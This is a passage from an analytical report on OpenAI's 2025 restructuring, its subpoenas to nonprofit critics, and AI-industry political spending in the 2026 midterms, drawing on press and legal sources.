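Not For Private Gain (2025) responded to the announcement with a second letter on 12 May, arguing that "control" could mean very little. A controlling shareholder can normally elect directors but doesn't manage the company, and the directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh profit against its purpose whoever elected them. Only large shareholders can sue to enforce that purpose, and the letter said there was no reported Delaware case of one doing so. The signatories asked that the company's founding document put the mission first and that the nonprofit have enough power to enforce this, including the power to dismiss directors. They would also accept equally strong outside enforcement in place of the nonprofit's power.

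OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta three days later that the nonprofit would be able to remove directors "at any time, for any reason". Agreeing on the broader terms took until October. The California Attorney General signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 27 October (California Attorney General, 2025). Jennings said in a statement the next day that she did not object to the restructuring, and OpenAI then completed it. The table compares the terms with the main safeguards the critics wanted to preserve.

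| Safeguard | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | No | Only in decisions about safety and security |
| The nonprofit controls the company | No | It appoints directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can halt a model's release |
| The attorneys general can protect the mission | Hardly at all | Yes, through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed conditions |
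| Most directors are independent | No requirement | Yes, but the company's board judges who is independent |
| Investors' profits are capped | Not mentioned | No |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No |
| OpenAI will stop competing and assist a safer project | Not mentioned | Yes, through the Charter, but not in the company's founding document |

One of the most important terms was the safety committee's power to halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum says that the committee "has and will continue to have" this authority, which the nonprofit's board had already set out in an unpublished document of September 2024. The attorneys general prevented OpenAI from weakening the committee without notice, but did not create a new check on the company. They also gained regular meetings with its executives and 21 days' warning before the nonprofit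 agrees to certain major changes, such as a change in the company's mission.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The critics regretted that the mission did not also come first in other matters, such as lobbying. The duty to put the mission first on safety resembles their request of 12 May, but Jennings says she had focused on putting the mission first since her review began. It is therefore hard to tell whether the critics gave the attorneys general the idea or supported one they already had.

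The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft owned about 27%. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Early reports about the restructuring had put the nonprofit's new stake at about $30 billion. Its earlier stake was reportedly around 2%, plus all profits above the caps. The 26% stake is probably the better deal if OpenAI is merely very successful, but the nonprofit may have given up far more than it received if AGI produces the enormous profits that OpenAI's leaders once predicted. The critics also worried that the warrant would reward the Foundation for favouring speed when caution would be better for the public.

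### The same people on both boards

When the restructuring took effect, all of the nonprofit's directors except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but nearly all the people who would use that power would be judging themselves. Not For Private Gain argued that if these directors were loyal mainly to the company, the power would be "effectively meaningless".

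The boards still overlapped to the same extent in January 2026, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, one of the nonprofits OpenAI had subpoenaed, told the Chronicle that the two organisations were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". By contrast, she said, the foundations that emerged when California's nonprofit health insurers became businesses in the 1990s had separate boards. OpenAI did not answer the Chronicle's questions. Taylor had earlier presented the connection as an advantage, saying the Foundation would have more to give away as the company grew.

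Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A possible counterexample is that the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he soon returned with the support of almost all the staff, and OpenAI then rebuilt the board. The board therefore had the legal power to act, but using that power was difficult.

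The attorneys general partly anticipated this problem. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, and by 28 October 2026 at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board. Under California's terms, OpenAI can meet the second requirement by taking a current director off the company's board, instead of appointing a newcomer with relevant expertise, as the critics had hoped.

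## OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics

In August 2025, OpenAI was serving subpoenas on nonprofits that had criticised it, while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were still reviewing its restructuring. Many of the demands concerned Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI and whom it suspected of backing its critics. Others were much broader, including a demand for everything one group had written about SB 53, the California safety bill that the group was then trying to get passed.

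### How Musk's lawsuit gave OpenAI the power

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. In a US federal lawsuit, each side's lawyers can, without a judge's permission, subpoena people and organisations that aren't part of the case. The information must be relevant to the case and worth the trouble of producing. If the recipient objects, the sender must either drop the demand or ask the court to enforce it. The recipient can also ask the court to cancel the subpoena. *Benjamin Mann motion to quash deposition subpoena* (2025), from another case involving OpenAI, gives typical grounds: Mann wasn't a party, the side that subpoenaed him hadn't first tried to get the information from OpenAI, and testifying would be an undue burden.

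Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it tens of millions of dollars. In August 2024 he sued it in federal court in California, alleging that it had put business interests ahead of its founding purpose. In February 2025 he and other investors made a takeover bid, which OpenAI's board refused. OpenAI countersued on 9 April, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, a chronology of the case, and accused Musk of a "harassment campaign" meant to hold the company back. The countersuit gave OpenAI a reason to question outsiders, because if Musk was secretly paying its critics, that could be part of the harassment.

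The suspicion had some basis. Fortune (2025) reported that a court filing released on 21 August showed Musk had asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to help finance the bid. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed a letter of intent or made an offer. But since Musk had privately approached a man he had feuded with for nearly a decade, he might also have had allies that OpenAI didn't know about.

### The recipients

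Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reported that at least seven nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas by 20 October.

| Recipient | What it had done | Known part in Musk's suit |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Co-sponsored SB 53 and opposed the restructuring | Filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments |
| The Midas Project | Helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a critical report, and organised an open letter about the restructuring | None |
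| Ekō, a consumer campaign group | Campaigned to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission | None |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Took part in the Not For Private Gain campaign | None |
| San Francisco Foundation | Asked California's attorney general to protect the charity's assets | None |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) | Opposed the move towards a for-profit company | None |
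| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Campaigned on large-scale risks from AI and called for a pause in 2023 | None |

Encode had filed an amicus brief, which lets an outsider advise a court, on whether blocking the restructuring would serve the public interest. Filing it did not make Encode a party to the case. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, Michael Page, a litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later on the Not For Private Gain letter, wrote that LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō had filed no such brief. Page thought the link between these groups and Encode was that they had all campaigned against the restructuring.

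OpenAI also subpoenaed some individuals. According to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025), Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, received a subpoena in early August along with one for his employer. On 19 August, a process server came to Tyler Johnston's home in Oklahoma with subpoenas for him and The Midas Project, where he was the only employee. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, received a subpoena that month, and FLI received one on 2 October.

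Nearly all of these groups wanted reform. They wanted the nonprofit to keep control of OpenAI, or AI companies to disclose more about safety. FLI had called for a halt, but none of the requests OpenAI published concerned a pause. The company seems to have chosen its targets by the threat they posed to its plans rather than by how radical they were. It could complete the restructuring much more easily if two attorneys general did not object, and several of these groups were asking them to object.

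### The nine requests to Calvin

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the requests to Calvin himself. Six of the nine concerned Musk, his bid or people OpenAI connected with him. OpenAI asked for documents about:

- any part Musk had in founding Encode (request 1);
- any involvement by Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or FLI in Encode's work on OpenAI or the lawsuit (request 2), and Encode's communications with them on those subjects (request 3);
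- any donation, loan or investment from Musk, including ones that were only considered (request 4);
- any part Musk had in an open letter to OpenAI about the restructuring (request 8);
- the bid of February 2025, or any other attempt to buy OpenAI (request 9).

Even some of these were broad enough to cover emails that had nothing to do with Musk. FLI and Encode both work on AI policy, so OpenAI could have demanded an ordinary email between them about the company.

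Requests 5, 6 and 7 did not depend on a connection with Musk. In request 5, OpenAI asked for documents identifying every funder of Encode, with the amount and date of each contribution. This request is the easiest of the three to defend, because Musk could have sent money through an intermediary whose name Encode would not have recognized. But complying would also have revealed every donor who had no connection with him.

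Request 6 covered all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it. OpenAI already had its own records on this subject, but it could have learned from Encode what its critics were saying to one another, and perhaps to former employees and regulators, while the attorneys general were deciding what to do.

Request 7 covered everything concerning "SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI" and mentioned Musk only as an example, after the word "including". California's lawmakers were still considering the bill when the subpoena arrived, so a full answer would have revealed how Encode was lobbying for it and who was helping. SB 53 was partly a whistleblower bill, and Mowshowitz thought the people who had written to Encode about it probably included current or former OpenAI employees.

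Johnston's subpoena was similar but did not mention SB 53. OpenAI again asked for all funding sources and everything about its own governance, and it added a request about any potential investment in OpenAI by a for-profit entity. Johnston said that answering in full would have meant naming everyone he had talked to about the restructuring, including reporters, congressional staff and former OpenAI employees.

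OpenAI wanted documents about legislation from LASST as well as Encode. Field reports that its requests to LASST covered SB 1047, the vetoed California safety bill, and AB 501, which might have barred OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company.

### Kwon's defence

Calvin described the subpoena in a widely read thread on X on 10 October, and Kwon replied the same day. He wrote that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit and that the company was defending itself. He added that Encode had been one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. Kwon thought it strange for a safety organisation to side with Musk, and reasonable to ask whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that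 Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, had earlier made a similar case, saying that the groups kept avoiding the question of who funded them and that their backers might own stakes in competitors worth billions of dollars.

Kwon also considered the procedure routine, since a subpoena carries no accusation and an organisation with nothing relevant can say so. He wrote that asking for "all" documents was standard, and that the lawyers on each side then narrowed the request through objections and negotiation. Calvin had said that a sheriff's deputy served him at home as he sat down to dinner. Kwon answered that OpenAI's law firm had used its normal vendor, that deputies often serve papers as a part-time job, and that somebody had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

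He wrote that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only commented on harmonising the bill with other standards. He added that OpenAI was among the first companies to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI and was one of the few that tested models with the American and British government institutes.

Ray Seilie, a litigator, told NBC News that if OpenAI had wanted to harass Calvin, it could have made him answer questions under oath for a full day. It asked only for documents, which suggested to Seilie that the company sincerely suspected a link between Encode and Musk, even if it was wrong.

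### Whether the defence fits the requests

Kwon's point about the brief applies only to Encode. Encode chose to enter the case, and OpenAI could fairly wonder why, but the obvious answer was that the group objected to the restructuring for its own reasons. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, said that most people in AI safety shared its scepticism. Page wrote that nonprofits often file amicus briefs and that companies very rarely subpoena them for it. He added that Delaware's attorney general had filed one in the same case, and that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding. Page was himself a critic of the restructuring, but Timothy Lee, a journalist who said he had covered such cases for 20 years, had never heard of a company behaving this way.

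Kwon gave a looser reason for subpoenaing the groups that had filed nothing. He said they had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that some of them, such as The Midas Project, were "suddenly newly formed". Johnston replied that his organisation was 19 months old and had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. He told Field that its public tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 the previous year, and that if Musk was paying, he was being "very thrifty about it". The Midas Project's age means it was formed in about March 2024, shortly after Musk first sued OpenAI in a state court, so Kwon was roughly right about the order of events. But it was also formed nine months before OpenAI announced the plan it was supposedly created to oppose.

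Agreeing with Musk about the restructuring is poor evidence that a group works for him. By that reasoning, OpenAI could also have subpoenaed the three Nobel laureates who signed the open letter against its plan. OpenAI's even odder evidence about CANI was that the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street had once been called Tesla Street and that Musk knew nothing about it.

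Several critics said that OpenAI could have just asked them about Musk. It had met with the San Francisco Foundation months earlier, and Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, says her colleagues told the company at that meeting that they had no relationship with him. A company in a lawsuit doesn't have to take an opponent's word, but that would justify only the requests about Musk.

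Kwon's explanation for requesting "all" documents is also only partly convincing. Lawyers do start with broad requests, but request 7 would still have been about SB 53 if OpenAI had asked for fewer documents. Kwon did not explain what a state safety bill had to do with Musk's case. There is also little sign of the narrowing he described. Encode formally objected and handed over nothing, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon said the two sides' lawyers had been in contact, and that Calvin's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to respond about the rest. He wrote that discovery, the stage of a case in which the sides gather evidence, had closed by then and that this ended the matter.

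OpenAI let the matter drop, which is consistent with more than one motive for the subpoenas. It may have wanted to frighten its critics, which it had already done by serving the papers, or it may have been looking for evidence of Musk's involvement and accepted that there was none. Lee suggested a third possibility, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. He didn't consider that much better, and it became harder to use as an excuse once Kwon had read the requests and defended them.

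### The letter to Governor Newsom

OpenAI had written to Governor Gavin Newsom about SB 53 while the bill was still under negotiation. According to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), OpenAI wanted California to treat a company as compliant with the state's rules if it had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice.

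Kwon's phrase "comments for harmonization" fairly describes the letter's form. OpenAI did not propose that California have no rules, and the EU code places real obligations on companies that sign it. But OpenAI had already signed the code and was working with the federal testing institute, as Kwon pointed out, so its proposal would probably have put it in compliance with the California law before the law was enacted. Calvin called the proposal an attempt to gut the bill, because other large developers could have qualified the same way.

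So Kwon's claim that OpenAI did not oppose SB 53 is defensible only in a narrow sense. OpenAI may not have asked for a veto, but it asked for a change that could have removed most of the bill's effect on the companies it targeted. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, later wrote that the company had "worked to improve SB 53" and that the final version offered a clearer path to harmonising state and federal standards. Calvin said he laughed out loud when he read this, and that the post was one reason he spoke up. He had waited until Newsom signed the bill in late September because he did not want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from it.

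### What the magistrate judge decided

Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI "more broadly" for its conduct in discovery. Some of Calvin's supporters mistook this for a ruling against the subpoenas to the nonprofits.

In late August 2025, the judge in Musk's suit against OpenAI postponed further discovery on his bid for the company and on any involvement by Meta or Zuckerberg, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025), published on 29 August. The judge had earlier let OpenAI investigate the bid but reconsidered, citing "the scope of the discovery and potential discovery" that the company was trying "to drive through this opening". OpenAI had sought documents from Meta about its contacts with Musk. Meta replied that OpenAI should get them from Musk and xAI, and called the request "overly burdensome" (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyers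 said they had already supplied the relevant documents and that OpenAI's "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to that phase of the case (Malay Mail, 2025).

This undercut request 9 to Calvin, about the bid, and probably the parts of requests 2 and 3 about Meta. The judge did not rule on whether OpenAI could ask nonprofits to identify their donors or hand over their correspondence about SB 53. Encode refused and OpenAI did not press it further, so no judge had to decide. The order is still useful evidence because the judge, a neutral reader, also concluded that OpenAI's demands in the same case went too far.

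OpenAI had more direct ways to find out whom Musk was funding. In July a magistrate judge had held Musk responsible for producing his business emails from across his companies, according to Law360's *Musk's Business Emails Subject To Email Discovery In AI Suit* (2025). OpenAI had also subpoenaed Jared Birchall and Shivon Zilis, the two Musk associates named in its requests to Calvin. But MLex (2025) reported on 3 September that OpenAI had complained to the judge that both had failed to comply, and they acknowledged delays in collecting some of their messages. These delays gave OpenAI some reason to ask its critics for any correspondence with Musk or his associates, but not for correspondence that had nothing to do with Musk.

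### The cost to the recipients

Encode had three full-time employees. It found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that complying would require expensive searches and that fighting the subpoenas in court would cost about as much. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. He doubted even the narrower requests, because he found it "really hard" to see how any funding from Musk was relevant to the lawsuit.

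The Midas Project had promised confidentiality to some of its sources. *The OpenAI Files* drew on private conversations with former employees, and the group held personal information about people who had signed its open letter. Johnston's lawyers told him he did not have to hand over everything OpenAI had asked for, and as of October he had not.

After the subpoena, he tried to buy insurance for legal costs, but every insurer turned him down, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* attributes the refusals to news coverage of the dispute. OpenAI may not have foreseen this, but a small watchdog that can't get insurance has a strong reason to be careful about what it publishes.

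The subpoenas didn't silence the groups that disclosed them. Encode kept lobbying for SB 53 until it became law, and Not For Private Gain, whose campaign Encode and LASST had joined, went on criticising the restructuring after OpenAI completed it. If the subpoenas deterred anyone, it was people who saw what happened to Johnston and decided not to talk to him, and nobody can count them. Bell called the subpoenas "a bit of a distraction technique", because journalists were now writing about them instead of about what would happen to the charity's assets.

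### Dissent among OpenAI's staff

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded on X within hours of Calvin's thread. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great", that saying so might put his career at risk, and that the views were his own. He believed Musk was "certainly out to get us" but thought OpenAI could fight him using what was already public, and could engage constructively with a bill like SB 53. He warned his colleagues against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

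Achiam compared the episode with the exit agreements of 2024, which he considered OpenAI's most serious crisis. He said he was reassured then by how quickly everyone acted to correct the mistake. He concluded that OpenAI could lose the public's trust if it even seemed to be targeting "the little guy".

Former colleagues were harsher. Helen Toner, who was on the board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, praised some of OpenAI's safety work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Steven Adler suspected that almost nobody at the company knew what was being done in its name. Richard Ngo, another former employee, also disliked the subpoenas, but when Lee described OpenAI's tactics as "scorched-earth", he called that "extremely hyperbolic".

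OpenAI had backed down over its exit agreements in 2024, but it did not back down over the subpoenas. Kwon posted a second defence, and OpenAI is not known to have withdrawn a subpoena or apologised to a recipient. One reason may be that the exit agreements had threatened the staff's own equity, while the subpoenas threatened only outsiders. Backing down would also have meant admitting, in the middle of a lawsuit, that OpenAI had misused the court's procedures, and Musk could have quoted the admission. Achiam's protest is good evidence that the critics had persuaded somebody inside the company, but not that they changed what the company did.

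### The trial and the missing link to Musk

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that he had sued too late. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding (DW).

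The verdict therefore did not confirm OpenAI's theory about its critics. No known evidence, from the trial or elsewhere, shows that Musk paid any of the seven groups to oppose the restructuring. Encode and The Midas Project have denied ever taking his money. Musk had donated to FLI years earlier, but openly donating to a group that works on AI risk is not a secret campaign against OpenAI.

OpenAI has not made public any payment or message that supports its suspicion, even though Musk was its opponent in court and had a duty to produce his own emails. This doesn't quite prove that there was no link, since the groups refused some of the requests and the judge postponed others. Kwon complained in October 2025 that most of OpenAI's questions "still haven't been answered".

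## Campaign money and claims about who funds the critics

In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was backing a new campaign fund that opposed the kind of AI law many of OpenAI's critics wanted. At the time, OpenAI was serving subpoenas to find out whether Elon Musk was paying its critics. The fund, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, an American political action committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) explains that it cannot donate to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns. Super PACs have to name their donors in filings with the Federal Election Commission. The nonprofits that work alongside them often don't, so critics of this spending call it "dark money". Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that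 AI companies, executives and investors gave super PACs and these nonprofits over $180 million before the 2026 midterm elections.

### Leading the Future and its donors

Leading the Future announced more than $100 million in commitments when it launched. Its backers included Brockman, the AI company Perplexity and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. The group wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

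The filings show a narrower base of donors than the launch suggested. Almost all of the money came from one couple and from one firm and its founders. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that the super PAC had received $75.8 million by 30 June 2026, including $12.5 million each from Brockman and his wife, Anna. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave a combined $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

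Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* (2025) quotes a person familiar with Fairshake's approach, who said it would help you if you were a pro-crypto politician and "tear you apart" if you were not. Defeating one politician was supposed to make others more careful. Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's former spokesman, became one of Leading the Future's two leaders.

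### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress in Manhattan, as its first target. Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a transparency law for frontier AI companies that New York adopted in December 2025. He also wanted mandatory reporting and independent safety testing.

Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025. By mid-February it had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Its ads criticised him for having worked at the data company Palantir and for accepting donations from Palantir employees. Joe Lonsdale, one of the group's backers, co-founded Palantir.

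The group spent about $8.3 million in total. A super PAC in the rival Public First network, which wants stronger AI safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting Bores, according to election filings cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. On 23 June 2026, Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%.

Bores's defeat is weak evidence that the attack worked. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* points out that Lasher was the favourite from the start and had endorsements from the governor and the retiring congressman, as well as at least $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg. Bores's odds on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future joined in to 31% the day before the vote. The attacks brought him national press coverage and probably attracted some of the money spent on his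 behalf.

The industry did not gain an ally in Lasher either. He said in his victory speech that he would not be "taking my cues" from either of the two big AI companies with an interest in the race. He had also promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres.

The warning to other politicians seems to have had little effect by November. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written major state AI laws, won seats in the House. Leading the Future could claim that 41 of its 48 candidates had won, but many were running in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs went to contested general election races. In one of those races, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

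### OpenAI's distance from the group

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, OpenAI said it had never donated to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign. It described the Brockmans' support as personal and said that OpenAI "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations".

That account was incomplete. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane had advised on setting up the group. People in AI policy also believed he had picked Vlasto to help lead it, and neither organisation denied this when asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs an affiliated nonprofit called Build American AI, told Transformer by text that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say".

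Leading the Future replied that OpenAI had never given money to it or its affiliates. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not funded Build American AI either, and that Lehane was no longer involved. Leamer may have written "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman, since Leading the Future funds his nonprofit. The super PAC's filings can't settle whether OpenAI funded Build American AI, because Build American AI doesn't have to disclose its donors. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its role in creating the super PAC. The evidence better supports a charge of omission, because OpenAI's statement describes the present relationship but leaves out Lehane's earlier help.

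OpenAI's employees had more influence than its outside critics over how its leaders handled the super PAC Leading the Future. They pressed Lehane about the group at a tense meeting in May, shortly before the company published its statement. Ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction the group had become and had no plans to donate more. Leading the Future had been expecting another $25 million from him and his wife. His message became public only at the end of September (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

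Brockman's message is unusually good evidence of influence because he cited the effect on staff as a concern and wasn't writing for the public. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* places his decision amid employees' anger after the Bores race, but he wrote to them almost two weeks before the primary, so Bores's defeat can't have been the reason. The months of attacks on Bores may have been. The $215,000 that seven OpenAI employees gave to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, can't have mattered much either if they gave it after he wrote. The press first reported those donations in July.

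In the same period, OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, after employees complained about that support. It endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315, which Build American AI then endorsed too. Leading the Future came out in favour of the RAISE Act after spending millions against the act's sponsor.

### Anthropic's money for the other side

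In the same political fight, Anthropic funded advocates of regulation. On 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to one Democratic and one Republican super PAC. The nonprofit's policy priorities included transparency from frontier developers, export controls on AI chips, and keeping state laws unless Congress passed something stronger. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July.

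News reports described the first donation as money for candidates, as in Bloomberg Government's headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). But when Anthropic (2026) announced the second donation, it said that both were for public education and policy work and that neither could be used to influence an election. This restriction has a limited effect, because a donation that pays for a nonprofit's other work can free money from other donors for campaigns. Dario Amodei separately gave $1 million to the Public First network.

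| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position on state AI laws | Override them with one national standard | Keep them unless Congress passes stronger safeguards |
| Largest known sources of money | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million, not for use in elections |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
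| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

In July, Anthropic called for independent testing, civil penalties and a way for governments to "slow or block the deployment" of models that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. These are demands for reform, and some would bind Anthropic too. Its donations did not fund a demand to stop AI development, and they are not evidence that it had yielded to a critic, because these reforms are its own policy positions.

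### Who pays for the safety advocates

People at OpenAI have suggested more than once that money is behind the criticism. Jason Kwon and the lawyer Ann O'Leary did so in 2025, and Sam Altman made a similar complaint in June 2026, two days after OpenAI distanced itself from the super PAC. *Sam Altman rules out donations in 2026 US elections, backs funding reform* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Altman had no plans to donate but sympathised with those who did. He said OpenAI had to be able to fight back if competitors were using money "to gang up on us". Leading the Future used a version of the argument in ads that attacked Bores for receiving support from rival PACs.

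Some of this is true. Large donors pay for much of the work on AI safety, and some of them have a stake in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of the field's biggest philanthropists, also invested. In the Bores race, a group funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen spent $3.3 million supporting Bores. Another group, which spent $2.5 million, had backing from AI workers and people linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

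Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given a quarter of that. As a nonprofit, Public First Action doesn't have to name its other donors, so the records don't show how concentrated the rest of the funding is. The description "a few wealthy donors" fits Leading the Future at least as well, and in its case the filings confirm the description.

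If Altman means to justify the super PAC as fighting back, he also has the order of events wrong. Leading the Future started in August 2025. Public First began months later to counter it, and Anthropic first donated in February 2026.

None of this shows that the advocates are insincere. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act before Public First spent anything on him. A reader of Transformer's article on the race thought he would be more credible if he wasn't "taking millions from Anthropic", but a super PAC can't give a candidate money, and Anthropic had barred the use of its donations in elections. It would be better evidence of insincerity if an advocate changed position after receiving a donation, or attacked OpenAI for something they excused at Anthropic.

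Donors can shape a movement without changing anyone's mind by funding the groups they already agree with. Those groups can then hire staff and buy advertisements, while others stay small. A reader has good reason to ask who funds an AI safety group, but still has to judge its argument about a bill separately.

Critics of OpenAI make the same kind of inference. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" while funding a group that opposes candidates who support it. This argument is stronger than the one against Bores, because Brockman chose where his own money went, and a donation is better evidence of the donor's priorities than of the recipient's. It is still not conclusive, since Brockman has said that being pro-AI does not mean being against regulation and that he disagreed with some of the group's spending.

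### The California ballot measure

OpenAI took a different approach to Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, and filed a competing ballot initiative. Common Sense had filed its own in October 2025, based on a bill restricting children's use of chatbots that California's governor had vetoed, according to an account republished by MEXC. OpenAI filed its narrower version in December. CalMatters (2026) reports that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, whereas Common Sense wanted new bans on children's use of certain AI systems. Under both measures, if both passed, the one with more votes would win.

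On 9 January 2026 the two sides merged their proposals. The joint measure would require companies to estimate users' ages, give parents more control and submit to independent safety audits. It would also ban child-targeted advertising and chatbots that foster emotional dependence, according to Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote the text. OpenAI therefore agreed to support rules that went well beyond its own proposal. Common Sense may have given up something too, since its summary of the joint measure doesn't mention the bans on access.

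Common Sense could threaten to ask voters for a strict law that the governor could not veto, and OpenAI would have had to campaign against a children's charity to stop it. OpenAI could threaten to keep its weaker measure on the ballot and spend heavily on it. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense, said he preferred an agreement to confusing voters with competing measures. Common Sense's influence is easier to see than that of critics in most disputes over safety frameworks, because OpenAI filed its measure in response to Common Sense's and then dropped it for a text that Common Sense had written.

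Other child-safety advocates were suspicious of the deal, and some told LAist that OpenAI might have feared an outright ban like Australia's on social media for children under 16. Putting a compromise that OpenAI could accept in 2026 into a ballot measure might also make it harder for the legislature to pass stricter rules later. According to Ballotpedia, California lawmakers generally need voters' approval to change a ballot measure that has passed, unless the measure itself says otherwise.

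## The word "doomer" and the claim to the middle ground

While OpenAI was asking who paid its critics, other people in and around the industry were dismissing critics as "doomers". The word, usually an insult, refers to people who think advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Many of them prefer to call themselves AI safety advocates, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces interviews with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. They warn that without more regulation, companies could build systems that nobody can control.

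### Who calls whom a doomer

The table lists the main uses of the word, and some close equivalents, in 2025 and 2026.
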